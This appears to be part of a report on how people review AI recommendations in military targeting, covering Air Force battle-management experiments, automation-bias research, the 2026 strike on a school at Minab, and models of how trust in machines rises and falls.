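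If a person takes 30 seconds to check an option, 6,000 options take 50 hours. A single reviewer would have a load of 50, and a crew of five could give each option only 3 seconds if they had to finish in an hour. The 30 seconds is an assumption, and a real check would probably take longer. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that human staff had taken about 16 minutes to produce three options, or more than five minutes each, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds.

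Claude added that the machines' options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as overlooking which kind of sensor a weapon needs in certain weather. To catch such an error, a reviewer has to know the weapon, the sensor and the forecast, which is hard in 30 seconds and close to impossible in 3.

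Claude's remark seems to conflict with the claim that the software was as accurate as people, though both could be true if the crews' own options were often flawed. Even at the same error rate, thirty times as many options would include thirty times as many bad ones. The Department of War mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, a rate that a single change to the algorithm would have raised above 90%. A batch of 6,000 options would include 1,800 bad ones at 70% validity and still 600 at 90%.

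Nobody had to read all 6,000. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, based partly on a visit to the event, describes software that ranked the available weapons, often with reasons, so that a battle manager could choose from the list. The ranking makes the load manageable, but it also determines which options a person is likely to consider. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, welcomes this. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he describes a human on the loop as someone for whom the computer does all the recommending, triaging, prioritising and sequencing, and "who will then just make some final decisions". In the usual sense of the terms, such a person is still in the loop because they make the decision, even though the computer does the analysis behind it.

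DASH 3, in September 2025, moved from single weapons to whole plans, such as how to strike a distant target or where to send aircraft whose base was damaged. US, Canadian and British personnel took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press release by Henley, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and the best machine reached 97%.

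On these figures, the machine was faster and its plans were better, so the human plans needed more checking. However, the comparison favors the software, partly because it sets the best of several machines against the typical human result. The 97% is also less informative because the press release omits how many plans the Air Force assessed, who assessed them, and whether the assessors knew which plans came from a machine.

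Ohlund gave further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training, with problems that spanned air, sea, space and electronic warfare. One participant was a fairly junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Secrecy rules kept real performance data out of the experiment, so everyone worked from unclassified approximations and about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the 97% figure had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Organisers also entered the effects of weather by hand. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

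These conditions make DASH 3 a poor guide to how an experienced crew would do on a familiar task. They matter less for the comparison of speed, because even crews working twice as fast would have needed more than nine minutes to do what the software did in less than one.

The experiments have continued in 2026 with larger problems, but the press releases on the 2025 rounds remain the main source of figures. In May, the Air Force combined the three functions from those rounds in an event called MASH, where tools from different companies passed their results to one another. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes a captain as saying that the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Another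 DASH round took place in July, but the official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

Chaining tools makes review harder. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the finished plan may also find it hard to tell which step went wrong.

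### Automation bias and time pressure

When the load is above 1, people cannot check every recommendation. They may also miss errors in the ones they do check because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a battle manager approves a weapon that cannot see through cloud. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as a better weapon left off the list.

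*AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and online volunteers decisions about teaching, some with AI suggestions and some without. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than people who saw none. The tutors did better than the volunteers but still got about two-thirds of these questions wrong when they saw only the AI's answer.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect among specialists. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what share of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI, which made substantial errors on about half of the images. In each session, half of the images had a time limit. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells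 for a common form of DNA sequencing.

The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. An earlier review found a similar 6% to 11% in other medical fields. The 7% is a share of all these estimates, including those where the AI was right, so experts who had been right and then saw wrong advice switched more than 7% of the time. Some of the switches may be ordinary inconsistency, because people who repeat an estimate after two weeks sometimes change it anyway, especially if it was close to 25%. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI to measure this.

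Time pressure made these reversals worse but not more common. With a time limit, the experts relied more on the AI, and their wrong answers were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. One plausible explanation is that time pressure increases reliance mainly when advice is slow to check and quick to accept. Reviewing a battle plan fits that description fairly well.

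The speed of the advice may also matter. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people watched the view from a simulated drone flying over dark terrain. Whenever an object came into sight, they had 2.5 seconds to decide whether it was a target, while an AI marked it red for a target or blue for a non-target. In half of the blocks, the AI answered instantly and was right 78% of the time. In the other half, it answered after roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

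When the AI was right, people answered correctly 87.1% of the time with fast advice and 90.3% with slow advice. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2% with fast advice and 61.1% with slow advice. Guessing would have given 50%, since there were only two possible answers. Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produced "blind compliance", while the delay gave people time to form their own view, which made them harder to sway with wrong advice.

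That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment cannot establish it because the two versions differed in accuracy as well as speed. Someone who noticed that the slow AI was usually right would have had good reason to follow it more, which makes the result more surprising but no easier to interpret. The paper also describes its design inconsistently, with dim light and a high workload throughout but alternating blocks of low and high workload in its account of the procedure.

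Seventeen people are also too few to estimate the size of the difference precisely. Suppose the gap between a person's scores with slow and fast advice had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across people. The 95% confidence interval around the measured difference of 10.9 points would run from about 1 point to 21. Each person saw only about 15 wrong answers from the slow AI, so individual scores were bound to be noisy. Baker and colleagues also report results from more than 11 million simulated team decisions, but these recombine the answers of the same 17 people and cannot make up for the small sample.

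Baker and colleagues combined the answers of eight people into simulated teams. These teams were 100% accurate when the slow AI gave wrong advice but only 74% accurate when the fast one did. Pooling judgements works when people make different mistakes. If they all follow the same bad advice, eight reviewers may catch few more errors than one reviewer would. Extra reviewers always lower the load in the formula, but they add much less protection if they all start from the same ranked list.

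People also differ in how readily they follow a machine. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make reviewers more credulous. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so trained military staff may behave differently.

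Overruling the machine more often would not necessarily improve results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI, but people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better, presumably by rejecting good advice as well as bad. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, but showed more promise on tasks that involved creating something.

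If the DASH 3 figures are right, the best machine is better at battle planning than the people who check it. A crew that produces viable plans 48% of the time may struggle to pick out the 3 bad plans in every 100 from the software, and may reject many good ones. But a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they reliably catch the worst errors, because a plan that puts a bomb on the wrong building is far worse than one that wastes fuel. The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly count right and wrong answers, so they reveal little about how well reviewers catch the worst errors.

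### Remedies for overloaded review

Every remedy has to reduce the number of recommendations people check, reduce the time each check takes, or make better use of the time available. Ranking reduces the number to check. If battle managers in DASH 2 had checked only the top three options for each of the 20 problems, they would have checked 60 options instead of 6,000. At 30 seconds each, that is half an hour's work, or a load of 0.5 for one person.

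One fault in the software can affect every option at the top of the list. If the software ignores cloud cover, it may overrate every weapon that needs a clear sky, and a reviewer who compares the top three will see three options with the same flaw. Adding an option from further down the list, or one from a different company's software, would give the reviewer something to compare them with.

Sampling is good at finding faults of this kind. A fault that spoils one option in five has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten options picked at random, and checking ten options takes five minutes. One of the DASH 2 tools had a fault of roughly this size, and a single correction raised its share of valid options from 70% to more than 90%. Rare faults need much larger samples. To have a 95% chance of including a fault that affects one option in a hundred, a reviewer has to check about 300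 options, which takes two and a half hours. Those 300 checks have only about a 26% chance of including a fault that affects one option in a thousand.

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises a fault on seeing it. Sampling can also show whether a tool is reliable enough for routine choices or needs to be switched off, but it leaves any option outside the sample unchecked. People still need to examine the options they intend to carry out, and to spend more than 30 seconds on each if lives depend on it.

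*Flow-by-Flow* favours the simpler approach of limiting how much material enters review. A battle manager could ask the software for three options per problem instead of 300. This gives up some of what the Air Force wants, since Ohlund values having many alternatives for crews to turn to as the situation changes. The software could hold the alternatives back until the crew asks for them, but the crew would then have to check them when it has the least time. Having a second AI do the checking would also reduce the crew's work, but that AI can make things up too.

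A compulsory pause before approval is meant to stop people from accepting advice by reflex, but it adds to their load. In the example with 60 options an hour, adding a 20-second pause to each 30-second review raises one person's load from 0.5 to 0.83. Under the assumptions behind the table of waiting times, the average wait rises from 30 seconds to more than four minutes. If a reviewer's load is already near 1, the same pause would create a backlog that never clears.

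Extra time does not guarantee better judgement either. In the *Raising the Stakes* (2025) experiment, people who had more at stake took longer over their decisions but, if anything, tended to defer more to wrong AI advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites earlier research in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's. Some of that advice was presumably right, so switching was not always a mistake. But if reviewers have nothing to look at except the recommendation, extra time may simply make them more likely to accept it.

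Asking people for their own judgement before they see the machine's gives them something to compare it with. The delayed advice in the drone experiment had a similar effect, if Baker and colleagues' explanation is right. However, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* also summarises an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the AI's advice first, and were about as accurate overall as people who had to decide before seeing it. The two groups may still have differed in how often they caught wrong advice.

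The main obstacle is time. At the pace Claude described for DASH 2, a crew would need about 107 minutes to produce one option of its own for each of the 20 problems, while the software produced all 6,000 of its options in an hour. Crews could produce their own options for only a few randomly chosen problems, or for only the most dangerous ones.

A less demanding version would have the crew write down, before seeing any options, the conditions an acceptable one must meet. For example, the weapon's sensor must work in the forecast weather, or the aircraft must have enough fuel to return. Software could then apply these conditions to all 6,000 options in seconds, and would reject options with the kind of error Claude described. It would catch only the problems the crew had thought of, so someone would still have to look closely at the few options the crew means to use.

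## The strike on the school at Minab

Battle managers in the Air Force's experiments chose among simulated targets, but American staff used AI to help choose real ones on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. That day, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Pentagon says human commanders make the decision to strike. Minab is the best-documented case of humans approving strikes at the pace of AI-assisted targeting, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of the public evidence comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists and from satellite images and video.

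### The school and the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Its building had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images showed the two separated years before the strike. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International study of satellite images in which a wall between them appears between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates new, separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and notes that Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017.

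Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. On 7 March, President Trump told reporters that the attack was "done by Iran". The next day, the open-source research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have that missile. By 11 March, the US military had preliminarily found that US forces were responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). An official later told the Associated Press, in a reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military almost immediately had evidence that the site of the school had been struck.

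On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility.

Sources differ on the number of dead, and some use the figure 168 to count different groups. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In March, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, used 168 for pupils and staff together (OHCHR, 2026). WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, a radio report on the formal investigation, gives another figure.

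| Origin of the figure | Killed | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission on Iran, September | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| UN human rights chief, March | 168 | No separate count | OHCHR |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | The New Arab |
| US news reports, March | At least 165 | "Many" | WBHM |
| US news reports, March | At least 175 | "Most" | The Intercept |

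The UN mission's count is probably the best available. It is one of the latest, and it comes within one of the local prosecutor's.

### What Maven does and what people still did

The software behind the target lists grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. At the time, analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat, and Maven's engineers built models to flag objects for them to examine. This history comes from *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the testimony of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to a House subcommittee. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took over.

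The Maven Smart System now brings intelligence from many sources, not just video, into one display, where staff can build, rank and share lists of proposed targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes AI-enabled systems that combined hundreds of intelligence sources into recommendations, with Maven at the centre and Anthropic's Claude as an extra reasoning layer inside it. According to Stanley, the platform has more than 50,000 users, and hundreds can work in it at the same time.

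In The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Pentagon officials stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself. Bloomberg's sources describe a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account, in which military records still labelled the school as an IRGC site and Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day.

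Both descriptions can be accurate if the software recommends and a commander approves. Maven gathered and analyzed much of the information, while people maintained the databases, vetted the proposed lists and decided what to strike. An approver who sees only what the software assembled from an old record is unlikely to discover that the record is wrong.

### One target every 86 seconds

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. This was the pace of the whole organisation. It would also be the time available to review each target only if a single person reviewed them all, one after another, on the day. The load formula implies that when many people work in parallel, each review can take longer without creating a backlog. Each target could get 14 minutes if 10 were under review at any moment, or 2.4 hours if 100 were. Planners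 can also vet fixed targets weeks before a war starts. The time anyone spent on the school could therefore have been much longer or much shorter than 86 seconds.

The pace was still a reported tenfold increase over what the military could process before Maven, according to Just Security. It was also about three times the campaign's average. Brennan gives a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which averages roughly one every four minutes.

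Official claims about the time saved are hard to compare because they probably describe different steps. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and also that the time to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. Bloomberg's sources say that work on the proposed target lists shrank from hours to minutes. None of these figures shows how long a person looked at one target. Cutting hours to minutes may do no harm if people had spent those hours searching databases and copying coordinates, but it is dangerous if they had also used the time to ask whether the information was still true.

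### What went wrong

The fullest account of the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, citing officials involved in the unpublished inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation. Despite its headline, it describes several failures that built on one another, most of which began before Maven made any recommendation.

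US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The correction never reached the people who would later need it, and the old label stayed for almost seven more years.

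The Pentagon's civilian-harm units were responsible for catching this kind of mistake, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced their staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

An order for a very large assault then came at the end of February, and staff finalised the target lists in minutes with Maven's help. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. This looks like an error of omission caused by automation bias, since staff apparently took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound. It was also a misunderstanding of what the tool was for, because the software does not perform that check and staff therefore could not calibrate their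 trust in it.

Three of CNN's sources said that staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it, The New Arab reports. This is compatible with the earlier account if the alerts showed only that a record was old. An old record can still be correct, and if many records are old, staff may learn to click past the alert. People seem to have wanted Maven to warn them that this particular record conflicted with other evidence.

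### The replies

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This fairly describes who maintains the databases, but it does not address why some users believed the software would identify deficiencies. A company that sells a system for combining intelligence could reasonably have warned users that the software wouldn't do this.

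A Pentagon spokesperson said the incident remained under investigation and declined to comment further. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the findings reached Central Command in April, but the report was delayed because the failures went back years and had several layers, and the military wanted to examine them further. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. It was still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

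David Petraeus, a retired US general, said at a conference on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. He is probably right, and his view is consistent with Bloomberg's account, in which Maven informed a human decision. But a person can make the final decision without verifying the target, so the question Democratic lawmakers asked in March is more useful. Common Dreams reports that they wanted to know whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified that the target was accurate.

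### Speed, data or staffing

If the 2019 correction had reached the main database, the school would presumably have stayed off the list, however fast the staff worked. If the record had still been wrong, giving reviewers an hour for each target would have helped only if they had checked another source, such as a recent satellite image, and that check takes minutes.

The missing staff matter because their job was to look elsewhere. If Central Command's one remaining specialist had tried to review 1,000 targets on the first day, they would have had 86 seconds for each, without sleep. The original team of ten would have had about 14 minutes. Reviewing the targets in advance would have allowed much more time. Over 20 eight-hour working days, one person could have spent almost 10 minutes on each target, and ten people could have spent more than an hour and a half. These figures assume that planners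 knew the targets a month ahead, which was surely untrue of some, but this compound had been in the databases for years.

Minab differs from a driver's takeover or a missile attack, where events set the deadline. A building does not move, so there was no physical limit on the time to check it. Commanders set the limit when they chose the date and size of the assault. They may have had good reasons, since an opening attack depends on surprise and the ships and crews at a base can leave. But while surprise is a reason to strike many places at once, it doesn't justify leaving the checking until the last days.

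Speed matters more when information goes out of date quickly. Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot flying towards an air-defence battery needs intelligence that quickly. But the intelligence about the Minab compound had been out of date for about a decade, so processing it faster only delivered the error sooner.

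On the available evidence, bad data started the failure and staff cuts removed the check most likely to catch it. Haste probably explains why nobody else caught it. The best evidence for that comes from CNN's sources, who describe people who had a warning and skipped it. Volume also multiplies errors, as with the thousands of options in DASH 2. If one record in 500 is badly wrong, a campaign that strikes 1,000 targets on its first day will hit about two wrong sites. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what militaries already do.

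The inquiry could still change this assessment. If it shows, for example, that a reviewer opened a current image of the school and approved the target anyway, time pressure or trust in Maven would deserve more of the blame.

### What changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World, which also draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff use more open-source information about civilian activity, and the rules for refreshing a planned target before a strike are stricter.

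These changes suit the failure well, and software can compare every record with recent images for thousands of sites at once. But Maven cannot correct the official databases, so a wrong label may survive there and reappear in the next plan unless a person fixes it. Staff once expected a warning that Maven could not give. Now that they have a better reason to expect one, the cases it misses will be harder to catch. The Yeshiva World lists new software and procedures but no new civilian-harm staff.

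In July, members of Congress from both parties proposed a different remedy. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that their bill would require human oversight of lethal AI-enabled weapons and, for its first five years, would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Missile defence would be exempt, presumably because there is no time for such a check. The rule might not have saved the school, because a second source helps only if it is independent of the first and more recent. The old database entry was a non-AI source, and a commander who checked Maven's recommendation against it would have found that the two agreed.

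*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This was probably the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Its witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and three research or policy institutions, with nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir to answer them. One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, later told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, and that when a machine does so much of the work of combining intelligence, one design flaw can cause outsized problems.

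The UN mission published its findings the day after the hearing. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. EconoTimes quotes the offence as an attack on a civilian object, while Shalev quotes it as an indiscriminate attack. Shalev adds that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The UN Human Rights Council had set up the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran, and its report also accuses Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

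### Maven's earlier record in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, looked for a longer pattern in Somalia. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Using that date, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI. It found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm, although advocates say AI makes targeting more accurate.

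The study counts against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but it is weak evidence that Maven made them more dangerous. The military does not disclose how many strikes the software aided, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without AI and have to rely on timing. If commanders struck more often over the same period, or under looser rules, civilian harm could have risen with or without Maven. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, so it is a poor guide to how the software would perform under tighter control. The early system also mainly detected objects in video, whereas the version in use in 2026 helped assemble whole target lists.

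Shabibi also describes a strike in which an accurate detection led to disaster. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, with most of their surveillance trained on it. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men in the vehicle died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He says that he and his two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

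If Barakat's account is right, the software made no mistake, because there was a vehicle. Someone then had to work out who was in it in the middle of a raid, with much less time than anyone had to assess the school at Minab.

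## How trust in a machine grows, falls and is measured

Some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike mistakenly trusted Maven to catch stale intelligence. People often confuse trust with reliance and trustworthiness, and separating the three makes such mistakes easier to understand. Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on a machine when something is at stake. Reliance is what the person does with the machine's output. Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves trust for a given task under given conditions, so it can change with the task or the weather.

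People can trust a machine without relying on it, for example when they don't have time to switch it on, and they can rely on one they don't trust. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, a guide for people who test military systems, mention experiments suggesting that people under stress will follow a robot into danger even if they neither trust it nor think it competent. Similarly, a reviewer with hundreds of options to check in an hour may accept most of them without being convinced that any of them is right.

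Calibrated trust leads people to rely on a machine where it performs well and not where it performs badly. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, gives examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

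Well-calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good results. The National Academies committee cites research in which calibration made no difference when the person and the machine tended to succeed and fail on the same cases. Someone who rightly doubts the machine on a hard case gains nothing if they would get that case wrong too. The committee adds that it can be sensible to rely on a machine that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important.

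### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people use it for that. A battle manager might trust planning software because its last fifty plans were sound, because the manager understands how it ranks weapons, or because the Air Force bought it for this job.

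Trust based on several of these grounds tends to be more stable than trust based on only one. If fifty good plans are the battle manager's only reason to trust the machine, one bad plan can destroy that trust. The mistake about Maven concerned its purpose, so a long run of accurate target lists would not have corrected it.

Trust between people is often based first on how the other person performs and later on faith in their intentions. Trust in a machine can develop in the opposite order, because a new operator has a manual that describes what the machine is for but no experience of how it performs.

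People also base their trust on reputation and feeling. Lee and See describe research in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. Automation can remove the cues that a feeling of trust depends on. An operator at a computerised plant told the researcher Shoshana Zuboff, "I used to listen to sounds the boiler makes." The operator had also judged the fire by its colour, and felt uncomfortable away from those sights and smells.

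Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies to examine why trust in automation varies. They divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the task and the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the machine.

People's disposition to trust machines varies with age, personality and culture. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25% in the United States. But it also cites earlier research on attitudes to robots in which Americans were the most positive, so these gaps may depend heavily on the survey questions.

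A trusting disposition does not seem to make someone a careless supervisor. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high for complacency about automation caught 53% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do. This is a single, surprising result, but it counts against simply choosing sceptics as supervisors.

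A heavy workload may lead operators to trust a machine less but rely on it more. Pearson (2016) had 126 people choose routes for a military convoy, and their trust in automated advice fell as their workload rose. But in the experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only job was to watch an automatic system noticed almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks were worse at noticing them. This held for experienced pilots and for rare faults.

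People's self-confidence also affects whether they use a machine. They tend to hand over a task when they trust the machine more than themselves, and otherwise to work by hand. When a car navigation aid made errors, drivers lost more trust in it in a city they knew than in one they did not. Operators of a machine that works too fast to follow are somewhat like the drivers in the unfamiliar city, because they have little basis for preferring their own judgement.

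### How experience changes trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe learned trust with a short formula. On a scale from 0 to 1, a person's trust after each task is

trust = a / (a + b)

where a adds up good experiences with the machine and b adds up bad ones. Each success adds a fixed amount to a. Each failure adds a fixed amount to b, which for most people is larger. The starting values of a and b stand for what the person believed beforehand. The model is Bayesian because it starts from the pattern of earlier users and revises its estimate of a person's starting values and weights each time that person reports their trust.

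Suppose someone begins undecided, with a = 2 and b = 2, so that trust is 0.5. A success adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 3 to b. After 20 successes, a is 22 and trust is 22/24, or 0.92. One failure then raises b to 5 and cuts trust to 22/27, or 0.81. The machine needs 33 successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.92.

If that failure had been another success, trust would have risen by only 0.003, about a thirtieth of the amount it fell. Much of this imbalance arose because trust was already high, so it had little room to rise. Even if successes and failures had equal weights, the failure would have moved trust 11 times as far as a success. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. People may well judge failures more harshly, as Guo and Yang's estimates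 of the weights suggest, but part of the difference would appear in anyone who mostly trusted the aid, even if they weighted successes and failures equally.

Over many tasks, trust in the worked example settles at

r / (r + 3(1 − r))

where r is the share of tasks that the machine gets right. Trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75, and at 99% it settles at 0.97. With equal weights it would settle at r itself. Trust below the success rate is not necessarily too low, since a failure may cost far more than a success gains.

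Trust also changes less with each new outcome as experience accumulates. After 200 successes, one failure lowers it by only about 0.01. If a software update then made the machine wrong half the time, trust would still be 0.87 after 20 more tasks, ten of them failures. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant, so their model was not designed for this case. However, Lee and See also report that trust takes time to fall after a fault and to recover.

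Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people with an average age of 24. Each person steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images, helped by an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model learned from the other 38 people, from that person's first ten ratings, and from one rating every ten trials after that.

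The model's typical error (the root mean square) was 0.072, rising to 0.085 when it received a new rating only every 25 trials. Two earlier models, adapted to use the same information, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. An error of 0.072 is small enough to be useful, but a harder test would have been to compare the model with the simple guess that trust stays where the person last reported it. Most people's ratings settled after the early trials, so that guess might have done well too.

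The model also fitted some people much better than others. Guo and Yang call the people it fitted well Bayesian decision makers. They also describe oscillators, whose trust swung widely from trial to trial, and disbelievers, who reported almost no trust whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 people almost always gave very low ratings. The model is least useful for oscillators, whose trust a supervisor would most want to predict.

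The formula gives every failure the same weight, but people's trust also depends on whether they can predict a fault. Lee and See describe experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. Operators can correct for a gauge that always reads ten degrees too high. They can also learn to work around a lasting fault once they understand it, and their trust then stops falling.

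Experience with a machine also depends on whether someone uses it. An operator who has switched off an automatic pump controller cannot see how well it would have worked, so they have no chance to correct their distrust. Two operators who begin with slightly different levels of trust can end up with very different ones, because the one who leaves the controller on gains confidence in it while the one who works by hand learns nothing about it. The National Academies committee notes that after highly reliable automation fails, people tend to divide into a group that still trusts it and a group that does not, and that their general disposition to trust explains little of the difference.

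### What speed hides from the operator

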